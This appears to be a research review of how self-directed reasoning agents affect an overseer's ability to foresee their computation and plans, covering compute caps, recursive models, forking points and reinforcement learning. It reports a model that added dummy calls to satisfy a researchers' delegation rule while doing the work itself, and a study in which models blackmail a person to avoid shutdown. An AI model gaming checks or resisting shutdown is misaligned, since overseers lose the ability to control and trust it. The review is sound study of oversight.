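Self-direction more clearly affects what an overseer can know about how much computation a simulation will take. Running Rule 30 for 1,000 steps from a single black cell means computing about a million cells. Anyone can work out that number beforehand without knowing what the last row will look like.

Langton's ant is an imaginary insect on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. Zwirn describes how it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step pattern indefinitely, building a straight line. A program could run the ant until the repetition begins. Before anyone had tried it, an overseer would have found nothing obvious in the rules to show whether simulating that program would take a minute or a year.

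An agent that thinks until it is satisfied can put its overseer in the same position. The runs of the agent with two success rates averaged 3.6 samples but had no maximum length, so an overseer who wanted to simulate one couldn't say in advance how many samples it would take. This matters much less over many runs, because the total for 1,000 independent runs would have a roughly 95% chance of falling between about 3,450 and 3,750 samples. The uncertainty is therefore most troublesome when one urgent run matters, or when the agent is new and nobody knows how long its runs tend to be.

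A cap on computation removes this difference. Suppose the overseer stops every run after 20 samples and has the agent take whichever option then looks better. Simulating a run then takes at most 20 samples, and a run that reaches the cap has a definite outcome, just as silence meant "no" for Lloyd's deciders, so the halting problem no longer arises. Lloyd's result about deadlines still applies, but equally to a fixed procedure with the same cap. If the agent otherwise follows its old rule, simulating it takes fewer samples on average than simulating a procedure that always takes 20, since the agent nearly always stops much sooner.

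The overseer can't tell from the cap what the agent will think about or which plan it will choose. Knowing about a cap can change how an agent reasons, so the overseer's copy must have the same cap and the same information about it. The cap also has to cover all the computation. A limit on model calls alone, like the one in Dahal and colleagues' system, would leave it uncertain how much computation a simulation needs, because a call to a reasoning model can be short or very long. A limit on the total text the models write would reduce that uncertainty, but if the agent can also run programs, the cap has to include their running time.

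## Fixed procedures and reasoning models compared

According to premise 1, a self-directed agent chooses each computation based on earlier results. How far this is true of a real system depends on who makes four decisions: how long to think, how many branches to follow, which subproblems to take on and when to stop. The designer can make each one before the run or leave it to the model.

| System | Length | Branching | Subproblems | Stopping point |
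|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth game search | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Majority voting | Model, within each sample | Designer | Model, within each sample | Designer sets the number of samples |
| Tree of thoughts | Designer | Designer | Model, at each step | Designer |
| Single reasoning model | Model, up to a cap | Model | Model | Model, up to a cap |
| Recursive language model | Model | Model, up to a cap on depth | Model | Model |
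| Agent that dispatches workers | Model, within a budget | Model | Model | Model, within a budget |

Most of these systems mix fixed steps with steps they choose themselves. A fixed-depth game search, such as Shannon's type A program, comes closest to a pure fixed procedure because, unless it prunes, its results affect only the move it returns, not which positions it examines.

Majority voting runs a model on the same question a set number of times, say 20, and submits the most common answer. The first answer can't affect the other 19 attempts. But a reasoning model still determines the length and direction of its chain of thought in each attempt, even though the voting procedure is fixed.

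In a tree of thoughts, a model writes several candidates for the next step of its reasoning, scores them, keeps the best few and continues from those. If the designer asks for five candidates from each surviving line of reasoning, keeps two lines and stops after three rounds, the model writes 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 candidates on every problem. An overseer can calculate that number beforehand but can't tell which two lines will survive each round, because that depends on the scores. Dahal and colleagues count sampling and tree methods among those that fix the structure of the computation before anyone knows what kind of work the problem needs.

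With a single reasoning model, the designer usually sets only a maximum length and leaves the other decisions to the model.

Some developers also train models to make these decisions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn when to reason for longer, how much computation to allocate and which tools to use. But an overseer can't tell from the word "agent" whether a model directs its own reasoning. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) notes that many agents make several model calls per problem in an order that people have specified.

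### Recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues' system lets a model decide how to divide a text that may be far too long for it to read at once. The system stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, split it up and send the pieces to further model calls. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the printed output. This process repeats until the model produces a final answer.

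A single decision by the model can launch many computations, as when it writes a loop that sends each of 1,000 lines to a separate call. The designer limits the depth of recursion, meaning how many levels of calls can be nested. At depth 1, each piece goes to an ordinary model, while at depth 2, the model that receives a piece can divide it again.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a more abstract version, in which the model writes special markers to open and close a subproblem. Opening a subproblem pauses the current work and starts a fresh context. The paper leaves the output undefined if the run never returns to the original problem, so an overseer who wants a guaranteed answer again needs a cap. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model reads only the part of the record that belongs to the current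 subproblem at each step. An overseer with a copy of the model therefore needs only that part to calculate the probabilities for its next step, however long the full record is.

Zhang and colleagues compared their recursive system with a compaction agent, which follows a nearly fixed procedure of working through a text and summarising what it has read whenever its memory is full. With GPT-5 as the main model, the recursive system scored 56.0 and the compaction agent 46.0 on OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions depend on nearly every line of a long text. On a harder version about pairs of entries, the scores were 58.0 and 0.1. Self-direction was not the only difference, since the compaction agent used a weaker model for its summaries and lost details that the recursive system could look up again. Still, a single division of labour written in advance seems unlikely to suit every long text.

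Greater freedom did not always help. When the depth limit rose from one to three, GPT-5's score on the pairs version of OOLONG rose from 58.0 to 76.0, but the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to errors in the model's code that spread to deeper calls.

GPT-5.2 did best on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems in five subjects, when it directed its own reasoning within a structure that people had partly supplied. It scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% in the recursive system, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when it had to find its own way of dividing the problem, then rose to 32.0% with the hints.

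The cost of a run was hard to predict. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of the model by itself, but the average was higher because the system took a long time to find an answer in a few runs. On OOLONG at depth 2, runs cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. An overseer who had watched a few typical runs could badly underestimate the cost of the next one.

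Dahal and colleagues used the recursive system as a baseline to see how well it delegated, but the underlying model often solved the problem in its own code instead. They then rejected any block of code that did not include a call to another model, but the model added dummy calls and continued to solve the problem itself. Eventually they removed loops, arithmetic and most other programming tools from the environment. Even then, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 kept trying to compute its answers there on LongCoT-mini, and the researchers reported an unrestricted run instead.

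The dummy calls are a small example of a reasoning path that the designers did not foresee. The rule required every block of code to contain a particular step, but the model could satisfy the rule without doing the work the researchers intended. The model's plan may not have changed, since it was going to submit an answer to the same problem either way.

### A controller and its workers

The agent that Dahal and colleagues built lets the model make more decisions than most systems do, but within a fixed routine. Its controller repeats the cycle described earlier, in four stages called assess, propose, evaluate and dispatch. In the assess stage, it updates a short account of the run. It doesn't see the remaining budget when it proposes next steps, so it can still suggest steps that would use a lot of it. When it evaluates the proposals, it can also decide to stop and submit a stored result.

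The evaluation stage resembles a judgement of the value of computation, but the controller makes it in words and doesn't calculate anything.

Each cycle takes at least four model calls before any worker starts. On a reasoning problem, each worker uses one call, so a controller that sends out one worker at a time uses at least five calls per cycle, and 100 calls allow at most 20 attempts or checks. If it sends out six workers at a time, it uses at least ten calls per cycle, and the same 100 calls allow up to 60. With only 25 calls, it can complete at most two cycles of that size.

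For comparison, the researchers built a "direct control" agent. It has the same workers and can give them the same kinds of instruction, but it chooses each action in a single call that includes the full history of the run. They tested both agents with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The limit was 100 calls per run for olympiad-style proofs, visual puzzles and LongCoT-mini, and 1,200 for ProgramBench. Each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks requires an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and its behavior when run. A ProgramBench worker is itself a coding agent and may make many calls.

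The agent with the four-stage cycle, which Dahal and colleagues call the meta-reasoning agent, scored higher in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. These are the results on ProgramBench, together with those of two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Model | Meta-reasoning | Direct control | Commercial agent |
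|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 63.7% | 58.0% (Codex) |
| Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 46.9% | Not tested |

The matched comparison tests how best to organise an agent's decisions, since both the meta-reasoning agent and the direct control agent decide what to work on, which results to build on and when to stop. If anything, the winning agent is the more rigidly organised, because it must go through the same four stages in the same order every time. Dahal and colleagues did not test a fixed procedure with the same workers, such as writing ten proofs, checking each one twice and submitting the best, so the result does not show that self-direction beats fixed procedures. They also changed the stages, the short account of the run and the controller's access to stored results together, so nobody can tell from the scores which change helped.

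The two agents differed greatly in when they stopped. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216. Meta-reasoning used between 89% and 101% across the three models. (It could exceed the limit because workers already running were allowed to finish.)

Part of that difference comes from the instructions. On ProgramBench, the meta-reasoning controller's prompt tells it to continue as long as budget remains and another worker would add any value. The prompt for direct control tells it to submit when the program is ready. In the terms of the earlier decision model, the first instruction sets the cost of a computation to zero until the budget runs out. That instruction did much to determine the stopping point, and an overseer who had read it could have predicted that most of the budget would be used.

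More calls do not fully explain the higher scores. When the allowance on ProgramBench rose from 400 to 1,200, direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. Over the same range, meta-reasoning with GPT-5.5 improved from 64.1% to 71.5%.

The researchers also recorded which earlier results each worker received. In the resulting graph, each node is a worker's output, and each link shows that one output was used to produce another. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, raising the allowance from 400 to 1,200 calls increased the meta-reasoning agent's nodes more than 2.5-fold and its links nearly fourfold. Direct control's graphs showed no comparable growth. Because the agent's links grew faster than its nodes, its average output in a longer run drew on more of the earlier results, as premise 1 describes.

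The number of possible choices grows much faster than the graph. Once a run has stored 20 results, the controller could give the next worker any of 2^20 selections of them, or about a million. As with the chess lines and the policies counted earlier, an overseer can't rule out any of these without knowing how the controller tends to choose. Its actual choices on the puzzles and LongCoT-mini were much narrower, since it never went back to many of the stored items and returned repeatedly to a few of its own notes.

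Premise 1 also depends on how well an agent judges its earlier results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the workers' stated confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. The controller's own verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. An agent that relied on the workers' confidence would still choose its next step based on earlier results, but its choices would partly reflect noise.

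The extra deliberation can also hurt performance. On ProgramBench, with Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, meta-reasoning scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with meta-reasoning at that limit. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the meta-reasoning agent fell behind even with the full budget. A preliminary look at those runs suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already correct.

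### How well models ration their thinking

An agent that chooses its own computations can choose them badly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw every question and its point value at the start, and had one budget of tokens to divide among them. It could skip questions, answer them in any order and return to them later. The researchers used 50 exams of each length and varied the order and point values of the same questions. They tested five fairly small models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

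The models mostly worked through the questions in the order on the page. The average correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean exactly the printed order. The models put less effort into later questions, and increasingly so as the exams got longer. Effort had little correlation with point values, at 0.00 in exams of five questions and 0.11 in exams of 20.

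The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used an average of 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve when given each one separately with up to 40,960 tokens. When advised to plan ahead, the smaller models spread their effort over more questions but didn't direct it towards the valuable ones.

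Fan and colleagues also came close to directly testing self-direction against a fixed procedure, which gave each question an equal share of the budget and had the model solve it separately. In exams of five questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. In exams of ten, there was almost no difference. In exams of 20, all seven models did better with the equal split, by an average of 5.0 points. The equal split may not account for all of that gain, because solving questions separately also keeps one question from distracting the model while it works on another. The procedure also fixed only the shares, and the model still directed its own reasoning within each question.

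Dahal and colleagues found that elaborate control helps in longer runs, which need not contradict this result. Their longer runs had more computation to spend on one problem, whereas a longer exam put more questions into a limited budget. The models and controls also differed. Self-direction seems to help when a long task requires building on intermediate results, and it can hurt when the task is only to divide a scarce resource among unrelated problems.

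In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a single decision, whether to answer now or think a little longer. They stopped two models with seven to eight billion weights after every 256 tokens of their reasoning on mathematics problems. At each of these checkpoints, they compared the model's immediate answer with its answers after four different 256-token continuations, each from the same starting text. The main study covered 218,280 checkpoints.

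For Qwen3-8B, a continuation corrected a wrong answer 26.6% of the time and spoiled a right one 1.4% of the time. For the other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%. If *q* is the probability that Qwen3's current answer is wrong, then on these averages another 256 tokens change its chance of being right by

0.266*q* − 0.014(1 − *q*).

This is positive whenever *q* is above 5%. If tokens were unlimited, Qwen3 should therefore continue unless it was at least 95% sure of its answer. But when several problems share a token budget, it would be better to use the tokens on the wrong answers that more thinking can correct.

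Chu and colleagues tested simple external programs for making that choice. One estimated only how likely the current answer was to be wrong. Compared with giving every problem equal turns, it improved average accuracy over the course of the budget by 1.78% for Qwen3 and 1.55% for the DeepSeek model. Two others also estimated whether further thinking would help, and their results ranged from 0.69% worse to 0.70% better than the first program's. A planner with perfect hindsight beat equal turns by 7.08% and 11.55% on groups of four problems, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

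Short-sightedness was part of the problem. On the same groups, a scheduler given the exact results of the next 256 tokens, but nothing beyond them, averaged 82.0% accuracy for Qwen3, while one that could plan several steps ahead with equally perfect information averaged 90.2%. The myopic policy has the same weakness. But all these programs made the decisions for the models, so the audit is evidence that choosing computations is hard, and only indirect evidence about how well reasoning models decide for themselves when to stop.

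Training can improve how a model rations its tokens. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights tests of three problems, which it had to answer in order within 512 or 1,024 tokens. They first trained it to predict, before solving each problem, whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512, or to mark the problem as one to skip. They then used reinforcement learning, awarding a point only when both the answer and the predicted range were correct.

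On papers that put harder problems first, the trained model scored an average of 0.93 out of 3 with 512 tokens. The original model scored 0.15, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion weights, scored 0.49. A version trained without the labels scored 0.68. With 1,024 tokens, that version scored 1.19, slightly more than the labelled version's 1.12. The labels seem to help most when tokens are scarce.

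### What poor choices mean for foresight

Premise 1 is therefore true of many current systems, to different degrees. Models now make decisions that designers once made, and this can improve results on long tasks. But the models in these studies are far from the ideal agents of metareasoning theory.

Poor rationing can make the order of reasoning easier to foresee. Fan and colleagues also tested four models on exams about short computer programs, where the correlation between printed order and solving order was 0.99. In the exams of 20 questions, these models did substantial work on only four or five. Anyone who had noticed the models' habit could guess that they would start at the top of the page and work down, and would probably be close, even though there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways to choose four questions and put them in order. To predict an ideal agent's order, an overseer would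 need to know the points for each question, how many tokens it would probably take and the agent's chance of solving it.

The same habit makes the *length* of each step harder to foresee. A model that starts on the first question with no clear point at which to give up may finish in a few hundred tokens or use most of the budget. An overseer who knows which question comes next may still not know which will be the last. The recursive system's expensive runs had a similar cause, since they went on for a long time without finding an answer.

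Better rationing would not necessarily make agents unpredictable. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the model's reasoning length fell within the range it had predicted 87–92% of the time. An overseer could read the label giving that range before the model began to solve the problem, and so get a rough forecast of its effort without simulating anything. But the forecast would come from the model itself and would cover only how long it was going to think. A label that correctly predicted 300 tokens of work on a server problem would not show whether the agent was about to delete files or move them.

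These studies measured scores, budgets and the record of completed runs, not how well anyone could foresee what the systems would do. The ProgramBench scores of 71.5% and 63.7% show which agent rebuilds programs better, but the better agent could be easier or harder to predict. A suitable experiment would show people an agent's instructions and several of its past runs, then ask them to predict its next computations and its final plan on a new task. The researchers would repeat this with a fixed procedure that used the same model.

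## How much the reasoning path changes the result

According to premise 4, different reasoning paths lead to different plans, almost always on the strong reading and only sometimes on the weak one. To test either reading, one has to distinguish three ways in which two runs can differ:

- In *wording*, when one run writes "so the total is 50" and the other writes "this gives 50".
- In *answer*, when one run concludes 50 and the other 48.
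- In *plan*, when one run frees disk space by deleting temporary files and the other by moving data to another team's disks.

If an agent's only outward action is to give an answer, a different answer means a different plan. But an agent that takes many actions can reach the same result by different plans. Both runs of the server agent free the space, so a test that measured only free space would count them as the same. Most experiments record answers or successes, so they can miss differences between plans that an overseer would care about.

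### Forking points

A language model continues from whatever it has already written, so one token can affect everything after it. A forking point is a position where the choice of a single token shifts the distribution of final answers. Suppose a model is asked who the British head of state is, and it begins "The current year is". It writes "2021" with probability 40% and "2024" with probability 60%. After "2021" it answers Queen Elizabeth 95% of the time, and after "2024" only 5% of the time. Before it writes the year, the probability of that answer is

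0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

One token later, it is either 95% or 5%. At an ordinary position, it would stay at about 41% whichever likely word came next.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use a similar example to introduce forking-paths analysis. The model first writes one response, choosing the most probable token each time. At every position in that response, the researchers swap in each reasonably probable alternative and have the model finish the text many times. If p(w) is the probability of token w at position t, and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after it, then the distribution at that position is

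o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w), summed over the tokens w.

The researchers then used a statistical model to find positions where o(t) changes abruptly. They found such positions in many of GPT-3.5's responses. In one response to a question about an actor, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of these positions were spaces or punctuation marks, which a reader would not recognise as decisions.

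Sampling noise can also look like a fork. If half of all completions end in a certain answer, an estimate from 20 completions is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so the estimates vary even when the true share stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with at least 200 completions for each alternative, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with eight billion weights. The distribution was smooth at almost all positions, with a few sharp forks, so most of the apparent sensitivity to single words had been sampling noise.

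That is evidence against the strong reading of premise 4, at least for short multiple-choice problems. But it doesn't make the answer of any single run predictable. If two answers are equally likely at the start, either a fork or a series of small shifts must still determine which one the run reaches. Finding the forks also takes a lot of computation. The 2026 study used 1.77 billion tokens, and an overseer could hardly repeat that for every task.

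A model's uncertainty about its next token is a poor guide to which points in its reasoning affect the answer, because much of that uncertainty can concern only wording. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long chain of thought about a geometry problem. During the first quarter of the text, the estimated chance of ending with the right answer swung between 62% and 100% as the model made and then corrected a calculation error. After that, the answer was settled. Yet six of the ten positions with the most uncertainty about the next token came in the settled part, where the options were interchangeable phrases.

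### Which steps matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) resampled whole sentences instead of tokens. The paper tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems, with chains of thought averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, it compared the final answers from 100 completions that kept the sentence with those from completions that replaced it with one of different meaning. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

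One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A run reaches 19 if the model decides to check the first digit, and the remaining arithmetic is easy.

Planning and turning back are metareasoning, so the steps with the largest effects are the ones a self-directed agent decides itself. This is probably the best evidence for premise 4. But Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which the model's answers varied, which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Their results therefore show where runs diverge, but not how often.

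A model can also return to a thought after somebody removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the same idea again whenever it came back. Planning sentences were hard to eliminate, but removing them for good had a large effect on the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, and removing them made almost no difference. So two reasoning paths that separate at one sentence may soon rejoin, and an experiment that removes a sentence only once can underestimate how much its content matters.

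Not every result depends on a fork. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model a prompt with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved growing portions of its chain of thought into a prompt without the hint. The share of completions that gave the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible, so an overseer looking for the moment of decision would not have found one.

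Agents that act in many steps seem to have forks too. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), success on long tasks typically depends on a few "crucial forks", such as choosing the right tool or correctly reading an important result. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that had to fix a numerical bug. In the original run, it opened the test file at its third turn, found the relevant constant, changed one line and passed. In a second run from the same point, it opened the documentation instead, never found the constant, and failed. The paper warns that one pair of runs doesn't prove that the choice of file caused the difference, because later turns also varied at random.

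### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

If each step can send a run in another direction, longer runs should end up further apart. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this by asking whether a model that fails on the same task repeatedly fails in the same way each time. They divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

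Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is variance divided by error, or the share of the error that comes from inconsistency. Suppose the right answer is 10 and error is the squared distance from it:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
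| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version of this formula that compares probability distributions, but the idea is the same.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on tasks including graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

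In every setting, models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. To check whether this was only because harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more scattered errors, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. On the science questions and the software bugs, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

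The same study found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a budget is set from outside and applies to every attempt, whereas the length of an attempt within a given budget depends partly on how that attempt is going. An attempt tends to run longer when the model has made a mistake or can't settle between two answers. Similarly, patients who spend longer in hospital are sicker on average, but that doesn't mean sending everyone home early would make them healthier. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they give models more room to backtrack and correct mistakes, though they did not test this explanation directly.

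Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom than a cause of an unsettled run. An overseer can still use it as a warning sign, since the result of an unusually long run is harder to predict.

Incoherence is different from unpredictability. The model that answers 9 or 11 is completely incoherent, but its answers vary less than those of the model that answers 10 or 14. Incoherence can also rise because bias falls, with no increase in variance. An overseer who has watched a few runs can expect a consistent error to recur, but can foresee only the rate of inconsistent ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

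They also did not measure plans. For software bugs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so two attempts that rewrote different parts of a program but passed the same tests counted as identical. On the science and general knowledge questions, each attempt had a different set of worked examples in the prompt, so part of the variance came from the input.

### When different paths agree

Many reasoning paths lead to the same answer because the problem has only one right answer. Zhou and Li (2026) give an example in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and has 110 left, and the task is to find how many he baked last year. One path works backwards from 110, adding 5, subtracting 15 and halving the result to get 50. Another solves 2x + 15 − 5 = 110, where x is last year's number. A third begins with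 2x = 110 − 10. One of their models used all three paths over 64 attempts and answered 50 every time.

Majority voting relies on this kind of agreement. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Single runs of Qwen3-8B averaged 68.7% correct, while the most common answer among 32 runs was correct 80.1% of the time.

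The first figure alone implies that at least 47% of pairs of independent runs on the same problem reach the same right answer, however different their chains of thought. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two independent runs both get it right with probability p². The average of p² over all the problems can't be lower than the square of the average p, which is 0.687², or about 47%.

Voting across several runs improves on a single run when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always win a vote among 32 runs. If it instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong. In the hot-mess study's terms, voting reduces variance but not bias. In both cases, the result of the vote is easier to foresee than that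 of one run.

A model can begin its reasoning in nearly the same way each time and still reach different answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 hard competition problems. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the original model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and 9.4 different answers. The trained model averaged 3.2 different openings, nearly all variations on "Alright, I have this problem", but still gave 8.0 different answers. An overseer who judged by the first few lines would have thought the trained model far more predictable than it was.

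How much reasoning paths converge also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) distinguish tasks in which the same steps solve every case, such as sorting bank transactions into 62 categories by purpose, from tasks in which the solver has to choose a strategy for each case, such as planning and competition programming. If an agent can only assign a transaction to one of 62 categories, an overseer can list all the possible results, no matter how many reasoning paths lead to them.

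Agents that write software fall somewhere in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is based on 60,000 runs on 500 real programming issues. Runs of the same agent on the same issue usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, but most of the outcomes agreed. The paper estimates that five attempts at an issue by one mid-range agent would all succeed 15.5% of the time, all fail 47.1% of the time, and have mixed results the remaining 37.4%. A stronger agent would have mixed results 27.1% of the time.

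A model's overall score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a set of 32 coding tasks with a model chosen because it was somewhat unreliable. The model passed 15 tasks every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16, but its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. An overseer could have forecast the next score closely without knowing which of the 16 tasks the model would fail.

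The clearest evidence that *plans* diverge comes from open-ended work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried four times to improve machine-learning methods on each of six scientific benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as using a stronger underlying model, appeared in every run. But success on one benchmark depended on a non-obvious way of reformulating what the method was trained to do, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. Four runs is a small sample, but the result is a concern for oversight because people are also likely to fail to foresee an idea that the agent itself finds only half the time.

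In the tasks that researchers have measured, most differences between reasoning paths do not affect the result, but a minority do, especially in planning. Premise 4 therefore looks true for these tasks only on its weak reading.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

If the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models also narrowed the range of solutions they reach, that would be evidence against the idea that training an agent to direct its own reasoning makes more plans available to it.

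Researchers usually measure this range with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A high k therefore reveals solutions that a model can reach but rarely does.

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported that models without reinforcement learning catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem. They concluded that current training mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues replied the same year that training for long enough does expand what a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains that the starting model matters because training has no success to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer. It also suggests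 that reinforcement learning sharpens skills a model already has and may add new ones near the edge of its ability.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the catching-up in newer measurements. They also built a hybrid in which the original model writes the text except at the positions, about 4% of the total, where the two models' top-ranked tokens differ. At those positions, the hybrid uses the trained model's token.

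| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

With one attempt, the trained model solves almost twice as many problems as the original. With 256, its advantage has gone. The hybrid nearly matches the trained model on the first attempt and beats it at 256, so a model can apparently gain most of the accuracy without losing as much variety. (The hybrid's lead over the original model at 256 could still be chance.)

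The hybrid is further evidence that a few choices matter a great deal. In a separate test, forcing the original model to start with "Alright" raised its success rate on single attempts from 10.0% to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check, lowered the rate to 4.5%. The benefit of pausing seems to depend on doing it at the right moment, which a rule written in advance did not capture.

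Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, so it would not show whether the model had come to solve each problem in fewer ways. Zhou and Li measured this directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, the player can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − (5 + 7), and a computer can list every solution. Between an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, one small model's success rate on single attempts rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

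The late model could often still complete kinds of solutions that it had stopped starting on its own. Zhou and Li picked 28 ways of starting a puzzle that the model had used at the early stage but never used in 320 attempts at the late stage. When they wrote the first number and operation for it, the late model completed a valid solution of that kind 53% of the time.

A few words in a user's instruction, or in a file the agent reads, might be enough to start a plan that would seem out of the agent's reach to an overseer who had watched 320 ordinary runs. Narrowing may therefore shrink the set of plans the agent can reach much less than the set an overseer normally sees.

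Narrowing is not inevitable either. Zhou and Li examined a model trained first on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose at each stage, while the variety of its first calculations stayed about the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher gives a little help on problems just beyond the model's ability, so that there is some success to reinforce. The method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. By late 2026, the dispute had moved from whether reinforcement learning narrows a model to which ways of training do so. An effect that depends on the training method fits the mixed counts of newly solvable problems in the earlier studies.

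None of this directly tests the argument's conclusion. Pass@k counts only correct solutions, so a model could lose correct solutions while gaining unexpected ways of going wrong. The results also compare a model before and after training, and a developer can use the trained model in a fixed procedure as easily as in a self-directed agent.

### Random sampling as a rival explanation

A self-directed agent and a fixed procedure built from the same model both involve randomness in word choice, so variation between the agent's runs is not by itself evidence that self-direction makes plans harder to foresee.

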